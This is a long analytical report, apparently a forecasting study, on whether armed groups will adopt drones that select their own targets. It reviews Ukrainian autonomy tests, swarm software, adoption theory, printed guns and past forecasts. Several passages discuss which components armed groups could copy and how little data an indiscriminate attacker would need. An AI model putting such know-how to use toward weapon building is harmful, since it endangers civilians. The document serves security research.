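The clearest case from Ukraine is a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, in which ten quadcopters reportedly cut their communications, searched an area and attacked what they found. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report that they killed two Russian soldiers and that the mission was a one-off. It says a manufacturer has "confirmed" the deaths, but the journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the claim rests on one industry figure, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and that Kyiv has not confirmed it.

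The drones were programmed to destroy anything in the area, which is a much easier task than telling a soldier from a farmer. The test may not have been the first of its kind. The makers of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter that can reportedly recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment, said in 2023 that they had already used its autonomous mode on a small scale. They started in commercial AI and moved to military work after the 2022 invasion.

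Trials outside the war have reached a similar point. In September 2026, Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone had chosen a target and bombed it, although this was only a demonstration and the drone relied on a map that a person had drawn.

After more than a dozen interviews, Euromaidan Press concluded in 2026 that weapons combining all these abilities don't exist yet. But one interviewee, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by Walrus, said both sides already had the capability but weren't using it widely. He expected use to grow within 18 months. His account fits the other evidence better, because a few drones have probably chosen targets in combat, and neither army trusts them enough to use them routinely.

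Some of that restraint comes from policy. Ukraine's stated principle is that a human stays involved in combat decisions. Smith argues in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that Ukraine already has most of what it needs for autonomous attacks within a set area, and that the remaining step is largely a change in doctrine. If so, more is technically possible than the rarity of such attacks suggests, and an armed group without that principle could launch them with less reliable systems.

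### Stacks and swarms

Most large groups of drones in Ukraine are what the defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn calls "stacks". In a stack, people fly several drones over the same place at different heights. The higher ones watch, the lower ones attack, and the crews pass information to one another. In a swarm, the drones coordinate their own behaviour. Pettyjohn found that there had been no true swarms in Ukraine, and terrorism researchers were still citing that judgement in 2025.

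Software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, casts doubt on that judgement. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025, describes a typical mission with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. A person sets the area and orders strikes on targets marked in the video. The drones then decide which attacks first and when, based on distance, battery power and remaining munitions. One Ukrainian unit had used the system more than 100 times.

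Swarmer says its early technology has been in combat since April 2024, according to Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*. If so, small swarms existed before 2025. The same article says pilots step in to attack manually, but an officer told the Wall Street Journal that "you set the target and they do the rest". Different units may use different versions. If pilots take over for every attack, the system is closer to automatic group flight.

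A third arrangement, between a stack and a swarm, has one operator direct many drones through planning software. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* warns against neglecting it, because a small team with little training could use it to send out tens of long-range drones. The Ukrainian cargo system is another example, since central software plans the routes.

So Pettyjohn's judgement still holds for large groups of drones, but no longer for groups of about three. Other units have launched up to eight drones at once, and tests have reached 25, but Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reports that the drones cost more and at one stage overloaded their own network with messages. In 2026 the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre, Danylo Tsvok, told AFP that swarms were "in the testing phase".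 In September the former CIA director David Petraeus was still speaking of "whoever gets drone swarms first" (Hauschild, *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*, 2026).

### Why drones do worse in the field than in demonstrations

Demonstrations usually take place in good light, with a target the software has seen before. On the battlefield, snow can confuse a model trained on summer footage, and the enemy can deliberately change how targets look. After Spiderweb, Russia repainted some of its aircraft, apparently to stop recognition software from matching them with stored images.

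A Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see, even though the models had trained on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. A German supplier, Merlin Hipp, said his company's model identified Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. That number is the model's confidence in its answer. A model can be 80 per cent confident and still be wrong much more often than one time in five, so the officer's experience is better evidence of reliability.

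Recognition may not be the hardest part. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes navigation systems for Ukrainian drones, said that matching terrain was one piece among 35 others that had to work well. If 35 parts each work 99 per cent of the time and fail independently, all of them will work together on only about 70 per cent of flights. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 97 per cent. Most integration work goes into that last fraction of a per cent of each part's reliability, and a short video of a successful flight doesn't show whether anybody has done it.

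An attack can also appear to be working until just before impact. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

### What could an armed group copy?

The parts transfer most easily, since both armies rely on commercial electronics. Much of the code also transfers easily. According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers save time and money by adapting open-source vision software, and train small models on small sets of images, some from social media. A group with competent programmers could begin the same way.

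The finished Ukrainian software is harder to copy. Bondar reports that an enemy can reproduce a drone's hardware within weeks, but that manufacturers encrypt the software to make it hard to study. A group that obtained working military modules through theft or from a patron could skip years of development, but that would be a leak of military equipment and would not meet the second condition of the forecasting question set out earlier.

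A lack of data is a larger obstacle for some purposes than for others. Smith writes that Ukraine's defence ministry holds more than two million hours of drone footage and millions of labelled military objects. No armed group has anything similar. But Ukraine needs this data to recognise Russian equipment under camouflage and to avoid hitting its own troops. A group that cared little about whom it hit could manage with far less data.

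Testing is probably the part of the armies' approach that clandestine groups would find hardest to copy. Ukrainian developers can try an update in combat, learn why it failed and try again within weeks, losing large numbers of drones in the process. A clandestine group has few drones to spare, and every test flight risks attracting attention. Production is probably a similar problem, since the Sahelian groups are short of drones.

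The evidence is mixed on whether autonomy reduces the need for trained crews. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use a drone's autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. *The Fourth Law*, from Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reports a prediction by Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company of the same name makes such systems, that a fully autonomous drone will be "like a grenade", usable by any soldier with basic skills. But War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, reports that even good targeting technology is useless without training. These views can both be right, because autonomy makes a working drone easier to use, but somebody still has to build, prepare and repair it. Armies then need skilled engineers in place of skilled pilots, and engineers may be harder to recruit.

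### Has any armed group used machine targeting?

No public source credibly documents an attack by a non-state armed group in which software chose the target. None of the African cases described earlier qualifies. Long-range drones of the kind Iran supplies to the Houthis normally fly to stored coordinates.

Reports in late 2024 described the most direct transfer of drones and skills from the war in Ukraine to an armed group. They said Ukrainian intelligence had sent about 150 FPV drones and around 20 experienced operators to Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, which then overthrew the Assad government in Syria. If the reports are accurate, a state can pass on its skills quickly. But Ukraine's decision to send operators suggests that these drones needed pilots.

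The absence of a documented case is weaker evidence than it seems. Small Wars Journal points out that an autonomous drone may leave no operator's log or video feed for investigators. The Chasiv Yar test took place on one of the most closely watched front lines, yet the public learned of it only two years later, when someone in the industry chose to talk about it.

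## Why do groups often not use technology they could obtain?

If armed groups don't yet use machines that choose their own targets, they may be unable to build them or may not want them enough to try. The history of terrorism gives little support for assuming that groups will use whatever they can get, as forecasts based on prices and model releases tend to do. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin notes in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* that most attacks still rely on familiar tools such as guns, bombs, knives and vehicles.

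### Adoption-capacity theory

In adoption-capacity theory, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether a group takes up a new way of fighting depends on how much money and other resources it requires (its "financial intensity") and how much the group must change its organisation. A group can manage that change only if it has enough "organisational capital", meaning the ability to alter how it recruits, trains and plans. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* tests the theory on suicide bombing, which requires little money (about $150 for the materials, by one estimate) but a lot of organisational change, because a group must find people willing to kill themselves and must cope with losing them.

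Horowitz analysed 233 groups that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person. A religiously motivated group had a 50 to 60 per cent probability of adopting suicide bombing in its first five years. That probability fell to 27 per cent by year 15 and 15 per cent by year 22. For non-religious groups it never exceeded 7.5 per cent. Horowitz argues that older groups contain people whose standing depends on the old methods, while religious networks pass on practical knowledge. Before its 1998 embassy bombings, al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but it still sent people to learn from Hezbollah.

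Andrea and Mauro Gilli dispute the result in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). They point out that Horowitz measured a group's age from its founding to 2006, even if it had disappeared long before. A group active only in 1983 therefore counts as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so their youth may only show that they formed when the tactic was already well known.

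Their other objection, which matters more for forecasting, is that Horowitz assumed every group had an interest in suicide bombing, so groups that didn't use it looked incapable. The Gillis added a rough measure of incentive, the number of armoured vehicles per soldier in the enemy's army, and a group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. Horowitz replied that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, which makes armoured vehicles a poor measure of incentive. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but it doesn't show that every group had an interest in suicide bombing. If a group never tries a weapon, we can't tell from that whether it could have used it. The FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, reportedly tried suicide bombing and failed, which is much better evidence of a limit on capacity.

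For autonomy, the theory predicts that money will matter less than reorganisation. A group would need programmers and testers, and the commanders who built its force of drone pilots might resist bringing them in, so the first user might be a young group with no drone unit to protect. JNIM's long period without a new technique fits this prediction, but it fits equally well with JNIM having seen no need for one.

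### Industry, openness and motive

Gilli and Gilli argue in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that drones spread slowly because advanced weapons require laboratories, test sites and experience that newcomers can't easily borrow, as well as a large organisation to support their use. Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France struggled to produce or adopt the three types of military drone the article examined. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Gilli and Gilli write that a single high-end drone needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground.

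In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, May 2016), the Gillis wrote that for armed groups, alternatives to drones such as mortars and car bombs were "just much more cost effective". Six months later Islamic State, which had plenty of mortars and car bombs, was bombing Iraqi troops from hobby drones. It kept the older weapons and used drones to make them more accurate. A forecaster who asks only whether a new weapon is better value than the old ones will miss cases in which a group wants both.

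Cronin is much more worried about drones. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) distinguishes closed innovation, in which states control access to inventions such as nuclear weapons, from open innovation, in which anyone can buy a technology and find new uses for it. According to a review by Hammes (2020), *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, Cronin's book *Power to the People* lists traits that make a weapon attractive to non-state groups, including being cheap, accessible, simple to use and easy to conceal.

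Cronin's main example is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel invented for industry. Imitators sold as many as 125 varieties, and governments were slow to restrict something that railway and mining companies wanted. Cronin collected 1,291 reported bombings and found that the vast majority were within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests that access mattered, although factories also tend to be near cities, railways and discontented workers. Hammes adds that regulation later reduced dynamite bombings in Europe.

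The Kalashnikov rifle fits the theory less well. The Soviet Union adopted it in 1948 but did not let it leave the country until 1956, according to Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-14*. For those eight years, a cheap, simple weapon hardly spread because one state controlled it. It then spread largely because governments built factories and supplied their allies. Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, wondered why the book covers these two inventions and not others. That is a bigger problem for a forecaster than she suggests, because we can't learn from two weapons that spread how many cheap, simple ones did not. Cronin had pointed out by 2020 that all the components of small autonomous weapons were on sale.

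*Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026), the most recent account, combines motives and access in one model. The internal factors are a group's goals, leaders, ideology, technical skills, and access to hardware, which depends on money and territory. The external factors that can encourage innovation are developments elsewhere, knowledge transfer, and pressure from a stronger enemy. Dass considers knowledge transfer the most important of these external factors.

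Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen shows why motives belong in the model. The group first adopted hobby drones in mid-2023, when they had been on sale for a decade. Its leader at the time, Khaled Batarfi, wanted to improve the image of a group in decline, and the Houthis helped it get the drones. Batarfi's decision and the Houthis' help explain the timing better than any change in the drones.

Dass's model works as a checklist of factors in adoption, but it can't predict when a group will adopt a technology. It doesn't weight the factors, and nearly all the groups Dass describes adopted drones, so it is hard to tell which factors were missing from groups that didn't.

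### Printed guns

The case of 3D-printed guns shows the importance of demand more clearly. On 5 May 2013, the year DJI released the Phantom, an American organisation called Defense Distributed published the design of the first almost entirely 3D-printed gun. *Printing Terror*, a study of right-wing extremists' use of such weapons, reports more than 100,000 downloads in two days. Within a week, two British journalists had printed the parts and carried them onto a Eurostar train. Commentators warned of hijackings and assassinations.

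The study found that a decade later, no hijackings or high-profile political assassinations had involved printed guns. In the most prominent killing linked to a printed gun, a gunman shot the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in New York in December 2024. Police said the man they arrested had a partly printed pistol.

Arrests for 3D-printed guns have risen much faster than attacks. *3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady, Yet Lower than 2023* (2024) counts one arrest worldwide in 2013, 142 in 2023 and 64 in the first half of 2024. About 60 per cent of the 342 arrests since 2013 came in the last eighteen months of that period. *Printing Terror* found 35 incidents involving right-wing extremists in 18 countries, with numbers growing from 2017. *3D-Printed Warfare* (Elkind, 2026) cites several studies that found a dramatic increase in incidents of all kinds since 2021.

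Hobby drones were routinely used in attacks about four years after they went on sale, while printed guns took about eight years to become a regular concern for police. This comparison overstates how quickly printed guns were adopted, because an arrest may involve only parts or design files. Printed guns are still uncommon in attacks, and an expert quoted by the Australian broadcaster SBS considers conventional firearms a far bigger global threat.

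Some of the delay occurred because good designs were not yet available. The 2013 design was a crude single-shot pistol, and later ones were much more reliable. A forecaster should measure the delay from when a version good enough to compete with the alternatives appears, which may be years after the first version.

The rest of the delay depends on what alternatives groups have. Elkind observes that jihadists have been slower than the far right to adopt 3D-printed guns, and offers two reasons. Jihadist propaganda recommends knives, vehicles and arson, which take little skill and arouse little suspicion, and no scholar from Islamic State or al-Qaeda appears to have issued a religious ruling on printed weapons. The first reason seems more important, since Dass found that groups adopted drones without much religious debate.

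Extremists who print guns often want something other than firepower. *Printing Terror* identifies four motives: the symbolic appeal of making a gun, adding to a stock of ordinary guns, avoiding a legal purchase that might alert the police, and making money from sales. A forecast based on how well the weapon works would miss at least two of these motives.

The scarcity of guns probably matters too. The research network GNET counted eight far-right cases involving young people in Britain and four in the United States, which has about five times as many people and far more guns. But making a gun at home is usually legal in the United States, so some of the difference may reflect what police can arrest people for.

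### Individuals and small cells

Drone plots outside war zones have achieved very little. Dass reviews recent cases in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* and finds that most failed. In October 2025 Belgian police arrested three young men suspected of planning a drone attack on politicians, including the prime minister. A British court jailed an engineering student who had built a drone for Islamic State. An American who was caught preparing to launch a drone pleaded guilty in September 2025 to planning an attack on a power station in Tennessee.

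Drones have been more useful to plotters in supporting roles. A Michigan National Guard member allegedly used one to survey an American military base before a planned shooting, and an Islamic State cell in India reportedly received weapons that a drone had carried across the border.

Some groups do use such technology. In August 2018, two drones exploded near President Nicolás Maduro at a military parade in Caracas, and the Venezuelan government said seven soldiers were hurt. But such attacks are hard to hide, so we would know if they were common. The small number of successful attacks is better evidence of how often groups use the technology than the large number of foiled plots, because the police find only some plots and people who give up leave no record.

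The drone was probably not the main difficulty in most of these cases. An attacker also needs a weapon to put on it, and often advice or contacts. Software that flies the drone doesn't help an attacker get any of these, and looking for them can attract attention. Elkind describes a former American guardsman charged with trying to supply 3D-printed guns to al-Qaeda. The FBI first noticed him discussing jihad on social media, and his supposed al-Qaeda contact was an undercover agent.

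Easier drones also have not yet attracted many people without technical skills. One of the Belgian suspects was studying cybersecurity, and the British student was working on a doctorate. A knife or a car is still much simpler than a drone for someone without such a background.

### What would autonomy add to cheap pilots?

Autonomy may add little for an armed group that already has pilots. A person can recognise a target in smoke and change plans mid-flight, and the FLA's first drone course took only 30 days. The group had enough pilots for its attack on Gao, and a larger attack would have required more drones rather than more autonomy.

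Dass reports that Islamic State had specialist factories that experimented with autonomous vehicles for car bombings, but the group kept sending suicide drivers. Horowitz describes suicide bombing as a way of substituting people for missiles and other expensive weapons, since the attacker can change the location or timing of the attack. A group with volunteers has less reason to spend time on a machine that does the same job less reliably.

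Pilots also send back video, which armed groups value as propaganda, and they give commanders some control over who is killed. A group that depends on local people for support would have reason to worry about software that mistakes them for soldiers.

The opposing argument is that autonomy removes limits that human pilots can't overcome. Kreps (2021), in *Democratizing Harm*, argues that AI lets weak actors do more with less, and calls their growing use of drones and autonomous capabilities "almost inevitable". Autonomy reduces the skill needed, since Ukrainian soldiers can learn a drone's autonomous functions in a day or less. It also reduces the number of pilots needed, which helps a small group that has few. Without autonomy, a pilot who has to stay in contact with the drone is exposed to attack or arrest until it hits.

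Kreps's evidence shows demand for drones more than demand for autonomy. She cites a study that found 440 armed-drone attacks by non-state groups, 433 of them in the Middle East and North Africa, but that count doesn't show that the groups were dissatisfied with human pilots.

A group could also get much of the benefit from terminal guidance without meeting the third condition of the forecasting question. Letting a machine choose the target becomes valuable mainly when a group has many more drones than pilots, or when nobody can safely stay in control until the end.

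Exposure is most serious for individuals and small cells in peaceful countries, who have no trained pilots and face a high risk of arrest. They may therefore gain the most from autonomy, but they are also the least able to integrate and test it. AI models that help with programming could narrow that gap, so progress in such models may matter more for small cells than for established groups.

### When does demand set the date?

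An attack needs a group that can carry it out and wants to, so it cannot happen until the components are good enough and a capable group wants to use them. If the components become good enough in 2028 but no capable group wants them until 2031, the earliest possible date is 2031, and cheaper models in 2027 would not bring it forward. But the two conditions are connected, because a group that would not spend a year on integration might spend a week on it.

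Failed attempts help show which date is later. Aum Shinrikyo bought helicopters and crashed them, so it wanted a capability it could not yet get to work. Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch did not use hobby drones for years after others had shown how, which suggests weak demand or a lack of help. There is little public evidence of armed groups trying and failing to use machines that choose their own targets. This suggests that weak demand is at least partly holding them back, although groups have good reason to hide their failures.

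Demand is most likely to determine the date if a reliable system is easy to copy while pilots are still plentiful, jamming is still rare and older weapons still work. Demand could then rise quickly if an enemy started jamming widely or killing pilots faster than a group could replace them, if the group acquired far more drones than it had people to fly, or if a new leader wanted the prestige of being first.

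A group may also start using a technology after somebody else carries out a successful attack with it. Elkind expects one successful jihadist attack with a 3D-printed weapon to make wider use much more likely. Similarly, the first proven attack by an autonomous machine might make groups that already have the parts and skills more likely to build and use one.

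## How accurate were earlier forecasts?

Since 2015, researchers have correctly predicted that armed groups would attack with more commodity drones. They have been much worse at predicting when this would happen, and nobody has yet documented the attacks by autonomous machines that several of them expected. None of the forecasts below included a numerical probability, and only one gave a timeframe in years.

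### Two forecasts just before Mosul

In October 2015 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, held a two-day wargame with players from armed forces, universities, the media and other organisations. Four teams of six to eight people represented two major powers, a minor power and a non-state group. Each team played every other team twice, which made 12 scenarios. Teams had 20 minutes to plan each move, and control officers then took 10 minutes to decide the most realistic outcome. Players could use only existing technology and did not have to use drones.

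According to CNAS's *Game of Drones* (June 2016), the non-state team gained more from drones than the states did because it had little air power to begin with. The team armed small commercial drones to attack soldiers, officials and civilians from a distance, and used others to find targets and film propaganda. The players also found that drones were easy to jam and in some scenarios made little or no difference to the outcome.

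Islamic State began bombing Iraqi troops from hobby drones less than five months after the report came out. *Islamic State Video Shows Weaponized Drones at War* (Hsu) pointed out the match with the prediction during the battle for Mosul. But the group had been scouting and filming with drones for more than a year when the game took place, so part of the prediction was already true. The game also overestimated the harm. The non-state team's drone attacks caused mass casualties, whereas the real bombing killed few people per attack.

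A wargame of this kind can show what a group might do with drones, but not when it will have them. The organisers gave the non-state team its drones. A real group has to buy them, make them work and train pilots, and the time this takes largely determines when it will be able to use them.

Rassler came closer to giving a probability in his October 2016 study. He rated a terrorist attack with a single remotely piloted drone as a "moderate probability" and expected the loss of life to be low to moderate. He also thought that Hezbollah's reported bombing that August might begin a wave of similar incidents "in the months, years and decades ahead".

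The wave of attacks began within weeks. Rassler was about right on deaths per attack, but "moderate probability" poorly described attacks that were soon happening dozens of times a month. His time range was so wide that almost any date would have fitted it.

Rassler's forecast used the word "moderate" without a number, so readers can't tell whether it was more accurate than always answering 50 per cent. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Rassler's forecast scores 0.09 if "moderate" meant 70 per cent, and 0.49 if it meant 30 per cent.

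### Forecasts about AI in 2018 and 2021

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) considered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, that is, by early 2023. Its 26 authors expected AI to enable more people to carry out particular attacks, including drone attacks. They also expected new kinds of attack, such as a swarm of thousands of micro-drones, which people could not feasibly control remotely.

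Many more groups now attack with drones, and ACLED counted 469 over five years. Brundage and colleagues predicted this increase but have so far been mostly wrong about its cause, since the main causes have been cheap aircraft and human pilots. No one has documented an attack by a swarm of thousands, but this is not strictly a failed prediction because the five years applied to the technology, not its use. They also described attacks as likely "if adequate defenses are not developed", a condition that makes the forecast hard to disprove. Their caution that much of robotics had progressed more slowly than other areas of AI has held up well.

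In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, has made AI part of both combat and daily operations. Former members told her that they began using it years ago. This supports the general forecast that AI would help more attackers, but using AI to help run operations is different from having a weapon that chooses its own target. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects the main effects to be gradual changes in propaganda, recruitment and planning.

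In November 2021 Kreps called increased non-state use of "both drones and AI-enabled autonomous capabilities" almost inevitable, and so far she appears to have been half right. Non-state drone use has clearly grown, though the trend was already well under way when she wrote. Of the 440 attacks in the study she cited, 99 per cent took place after August 2016. She also wrote that nobody had yet deployed a fully autonomous drone to engage a target. Five years later that still appears to be true of armed groups, though probably not of armies.

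### The Slaughterbots dispute

On 12 November 2017 Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, released *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film set in the near future. A company in the film sells palm-sized drones that recognise people's faces and kill them, and its chief executive says a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. Russell appears at the end and says the film shows the result of "integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have". Campaigners screened the film that month at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons.

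Paul Scharre of CNAS, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied in December. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) reproduces the opening of his article, in which he calls the scenario "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed. As quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he objected to four assumptions about its use: that governments would mass-produce micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence existed, that governments could not keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks.

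Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied to Scharre in January 2018. They disagreed with him mainly about scale. They argued that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because the number an attacker can use doesn't depend on how many pilots it has. They also thought the history of arms control contradicted Scharre's view that a ban would fail.

Scharre (2018) wrote *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* shortly after armed groups attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 home-made drones and a Saudi-flagged tanker with three remote-controlled boats. He expected more such attacks, with larger scale, greater autonomy and eventually swarming. He did not expect them to reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

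Nine years after the film, Scharre's forecast about production has held up better, though not by as much as he might have expected. Ukraine alone now builds millions of drones a year, so governments have shown that they can mass-produce small armed aircraft. But these drones are mostly larger than the ones in the film, people fly nearly all of them, and armies use them mainly against soldiers and equipment. Three years after the film, a sceptic commenting on the online essay *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* argued that micro-drones like those in the film were neither easy to make nor very useful, since there seemed to be no public project to build them. There is still no good evidence that any state is mass-producing such micro-drones.

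Whether drones can be stopped has turned out to depend on who is defending. Scharre was right that countermeasures already existed. When Russia launched 188 long-range drones at Ukraine on 26 November 2024, only 17 got past the defences, by Ukraine's count. But that was a country at war defending itself against large aircraft. In early 2025, American local police had no legal authority to bring down a threatening drone, even if they could buy the equipment to do it. The film exaggerated by presenting the drones as unstoppable, but it was more accurate about an ordinary street than about a battlefield.

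On state control, both sides focused on weapons escaping from governments, but in the clearest cases since then, governments chose to give them to others. Iran has supplied drones to the Houthis, and Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 to Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham. In 2022, Russell warned that stopping groups from converting civilian drones would be pointless if they could get finished weapons from a manufacturer.

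Scharre's doubt that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks has proved the least accurate. In October 2023 Hamas combined rockets, drones and ground forces in an assault on southern Israel, reportedly using 35 of its own one-way attack drones as well as small commercial ones. Gunmen did most of the killing, though, so the attack is better evidence of what a terrorist group can organise than of what drones can do. Attacks also still involve far fewer drones than the film shows. The early 2018 attack in Syria that prompted Scharre's prediction involved 13, and the 2026 attack at Gao involved about 25.

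No armed group has used drones as a weapon of mass destruction. This favours Scharre but doesn't refute Russell, who said that autonomous weapons could become one but gave no date. In 2022 Russell predicted more modestly that piloted or autonomous drones might raise civilian deaths in "atrocity" attacks from two figures to three. That has arguably happened at least once. In October 2023 drones hit a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, killing 89 people according to the government and more than 100 according to a monitoring group. Nobody claimed responsibility, and many of the dead were soldiers.

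The two sides hardly disagreed about home-made weapons, the part of their dispute closest to commodity autonomous capability. Scharre wrote that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop", and he compared it to terrorists' use of cars. Both sides took such weapons for granted, but none has yet appeared in the record. They were probably right that nobody could withhold the components, but neither paid much attention to whether a group would want to integrate them when it could use a human pilot.

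Choussat (2026) returned to the subject in July. Choussat grants that drone warfare still depends on people, because software can't reliably tell apart the camouflage, decoys and friendly troops on a battlefield, but argues that an attacker who wanted indiscriminate destruction would not need software that good. One reader of the essay, which also appeared online as *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, replied that simple means of killing have been available for decades and that we know roughly how often terrorists use them. The reply is a useful check because Choussat's argument is about what an attacker could do, and the forecast also depends on how many people would try.

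### The 2025 forecast of another burst

In March 2025 Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher, predicted that the war in Ukraine would set off a new surge in terrorist drone use. They were more specific than most earlier forecasters. They thought it highly likely that more groups would use FPV drones within several years, and they singled out jihadist groups in Africa. They expected human pilots working together to carry out massed attacks before autonomous swarms did. They argued that a group without territory, secure supplies or a state patron would struggle to keep up a large campaign, but might save up drones for a single big attack or a short series.

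Much of the forecast came true quickly. The FLA was flying FPV drones by June 2025. Its massed drone attack on Gao, a year after the forecast, was very close to what the forecast had described, although people flew the drones. ADF reports that armed drones also played a key role when ISWAP attacked Nigerian forces in four places at once in late October 2025. By October 2026, Allen had judged in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* that accessible drones had given non-state groups an advantage.

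The timing gave Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage some help, since JNIM and probably ISWAP had used FPV drones shortly before the forecast came out. It is also unclear whether these events amount to a "burst", because they did not say which measures would count. Attacks have risen steeply in Colombia and the Sahel, but fewer groups worldwide took up drones in 2025 than in an average year from 2021 to 2024, and JNIM went more than a year without showing a new technique. Their description of what the next attacks would look like was better than their headline prediction, and forecasters could reasonably copy that part.

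### Warnings that have not come true

Some warnings failed or came too early, and listing only the successful predictions would be misleading. The oldest of these warnings concerns chemical weapons. Aum Shinrikyo tested helicopters for a nerve gas attack in the 1990s, and in 2016 Rassler listed chemical, biological or radiological attack among the few ways a single drone could have strategic effects. More than thirty years after Aum's tests, no terrorist group is known to have caused mass casualties with a chemical attack by drone.

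Warnings about Western cities have a similar record. After *Slaughterbots* came out, an article in Lawfare called autonomous weapons "a real threat today" and urged governments to plan for malicious swarms in civilian areas, though it acknowledged that the technology might not yet be widely available. By March 2025, more than seven years later, no terrorist had carried out a successful drone attack in the United States or any other Western country, and most of the later plots that Dass reviewed also failed. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts were still warning of such threats in September 2026.

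The warnings may still have been reasonable. Seven years without an attack is weak evidence against an annual risk of 5 per cent, because at that rate there would be no attack in seven years about 70 per cent of the time. It is much stronger evidence against the view that an attack was imminent. If the annual chance were 50 per cent, seven years would pass without an attack less than 1 per cent of the time.

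Forecasts about armies and swarms have also been premature. In a 2014 report quoted by The Nation (2024), Scharre predicted that robots would let "tomorrow's forces" fight as a swarm. Twelve years later, most of the swarms in combat in Ukraine consist of about three drones. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre said it might take several decades before AI made war as fast as people can manage.

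### The scorecard

The table separates claims that their authors often combined.

| Forecast | Claim | Date or likelihood given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS wargame, 2015 | Armed groups attack with small commercial drones | None | True by late 2016 |
| Rassler, 2016 | A wave of piloted attacks, with few deaths in each | "Moderate probability"; months to decades | True within weeks |
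| *Slaughterbots*, 2017 | Autonomous micro-drones kill on a mass scale | Near future | No such attack |
| Scharre, 2018 | Larger drone attacks by armed groups | "Over time" | True, but with tens of drones |
| Scharre, 2018 | More autonomy, then swarming | "Eventually" | No documented attack |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | AI lets more people attack with drones | Technology plausible within five years | More attackers, but mainly because of cheap piloted drones |
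| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Swarms of thousands of micro-drones | Technology plausible within five years | No documented attack |
| Kreps, 2021 | More drone use by non-state groups | "Almost inevitable" | True |
| Kreps, 2021 | More AI-enabled autonomy in their hands | "Almost inevitable" | No documented attack in which software chose the target |
| Russell, 2022 | Deaths in atrocities rise from two figures to three | None | Arguably true at least once |
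| Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, 2025 | More groups fly FPV drones, and some mass them | FPV drones "highly likely" within several years | True within about a year |

All five claims about the spread of piloted drones came true, but there is no documented case of what the four claims about autonomous attacks predicted. The other two claims are hard to classify, because the cause differed from the one predicted or the evidence is thin. Most of the claims were too vague about timing to be proved wrong by any particular date.

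Piloted attacks also usually came sooner than the forecasts' wording implied, while autonomous ones are taking longer. A forecaster therefore can't correct for these errors by assuming that experts in this field always expect attacks too early or always too late. The forecasts about piloted drones mostly extended what a few groups were already doing with working equipment, whereas those about autonomy assumed that somebody would integrate existing components. Part of the difference in timing may arise because autonomous attacks are harder to recognise than piloted ones, but investigators are unlikely to have missed enough of them to explain all of it.

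Eleven claims are a small sample, and they are not independent. Rassler wrote the 2016 forecasts and contributed to the 2025 ones. Scharre worked at the think tank that ran the wargame, reviewed Rassler's 2016 study and was one of the 26 authors in 2018. Most of the claims also come from people who were worried enough to write about the subject. Sceptics made mistakes too, as the Gillis did in May 2016.

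### Did accurate warnings change policy in time?

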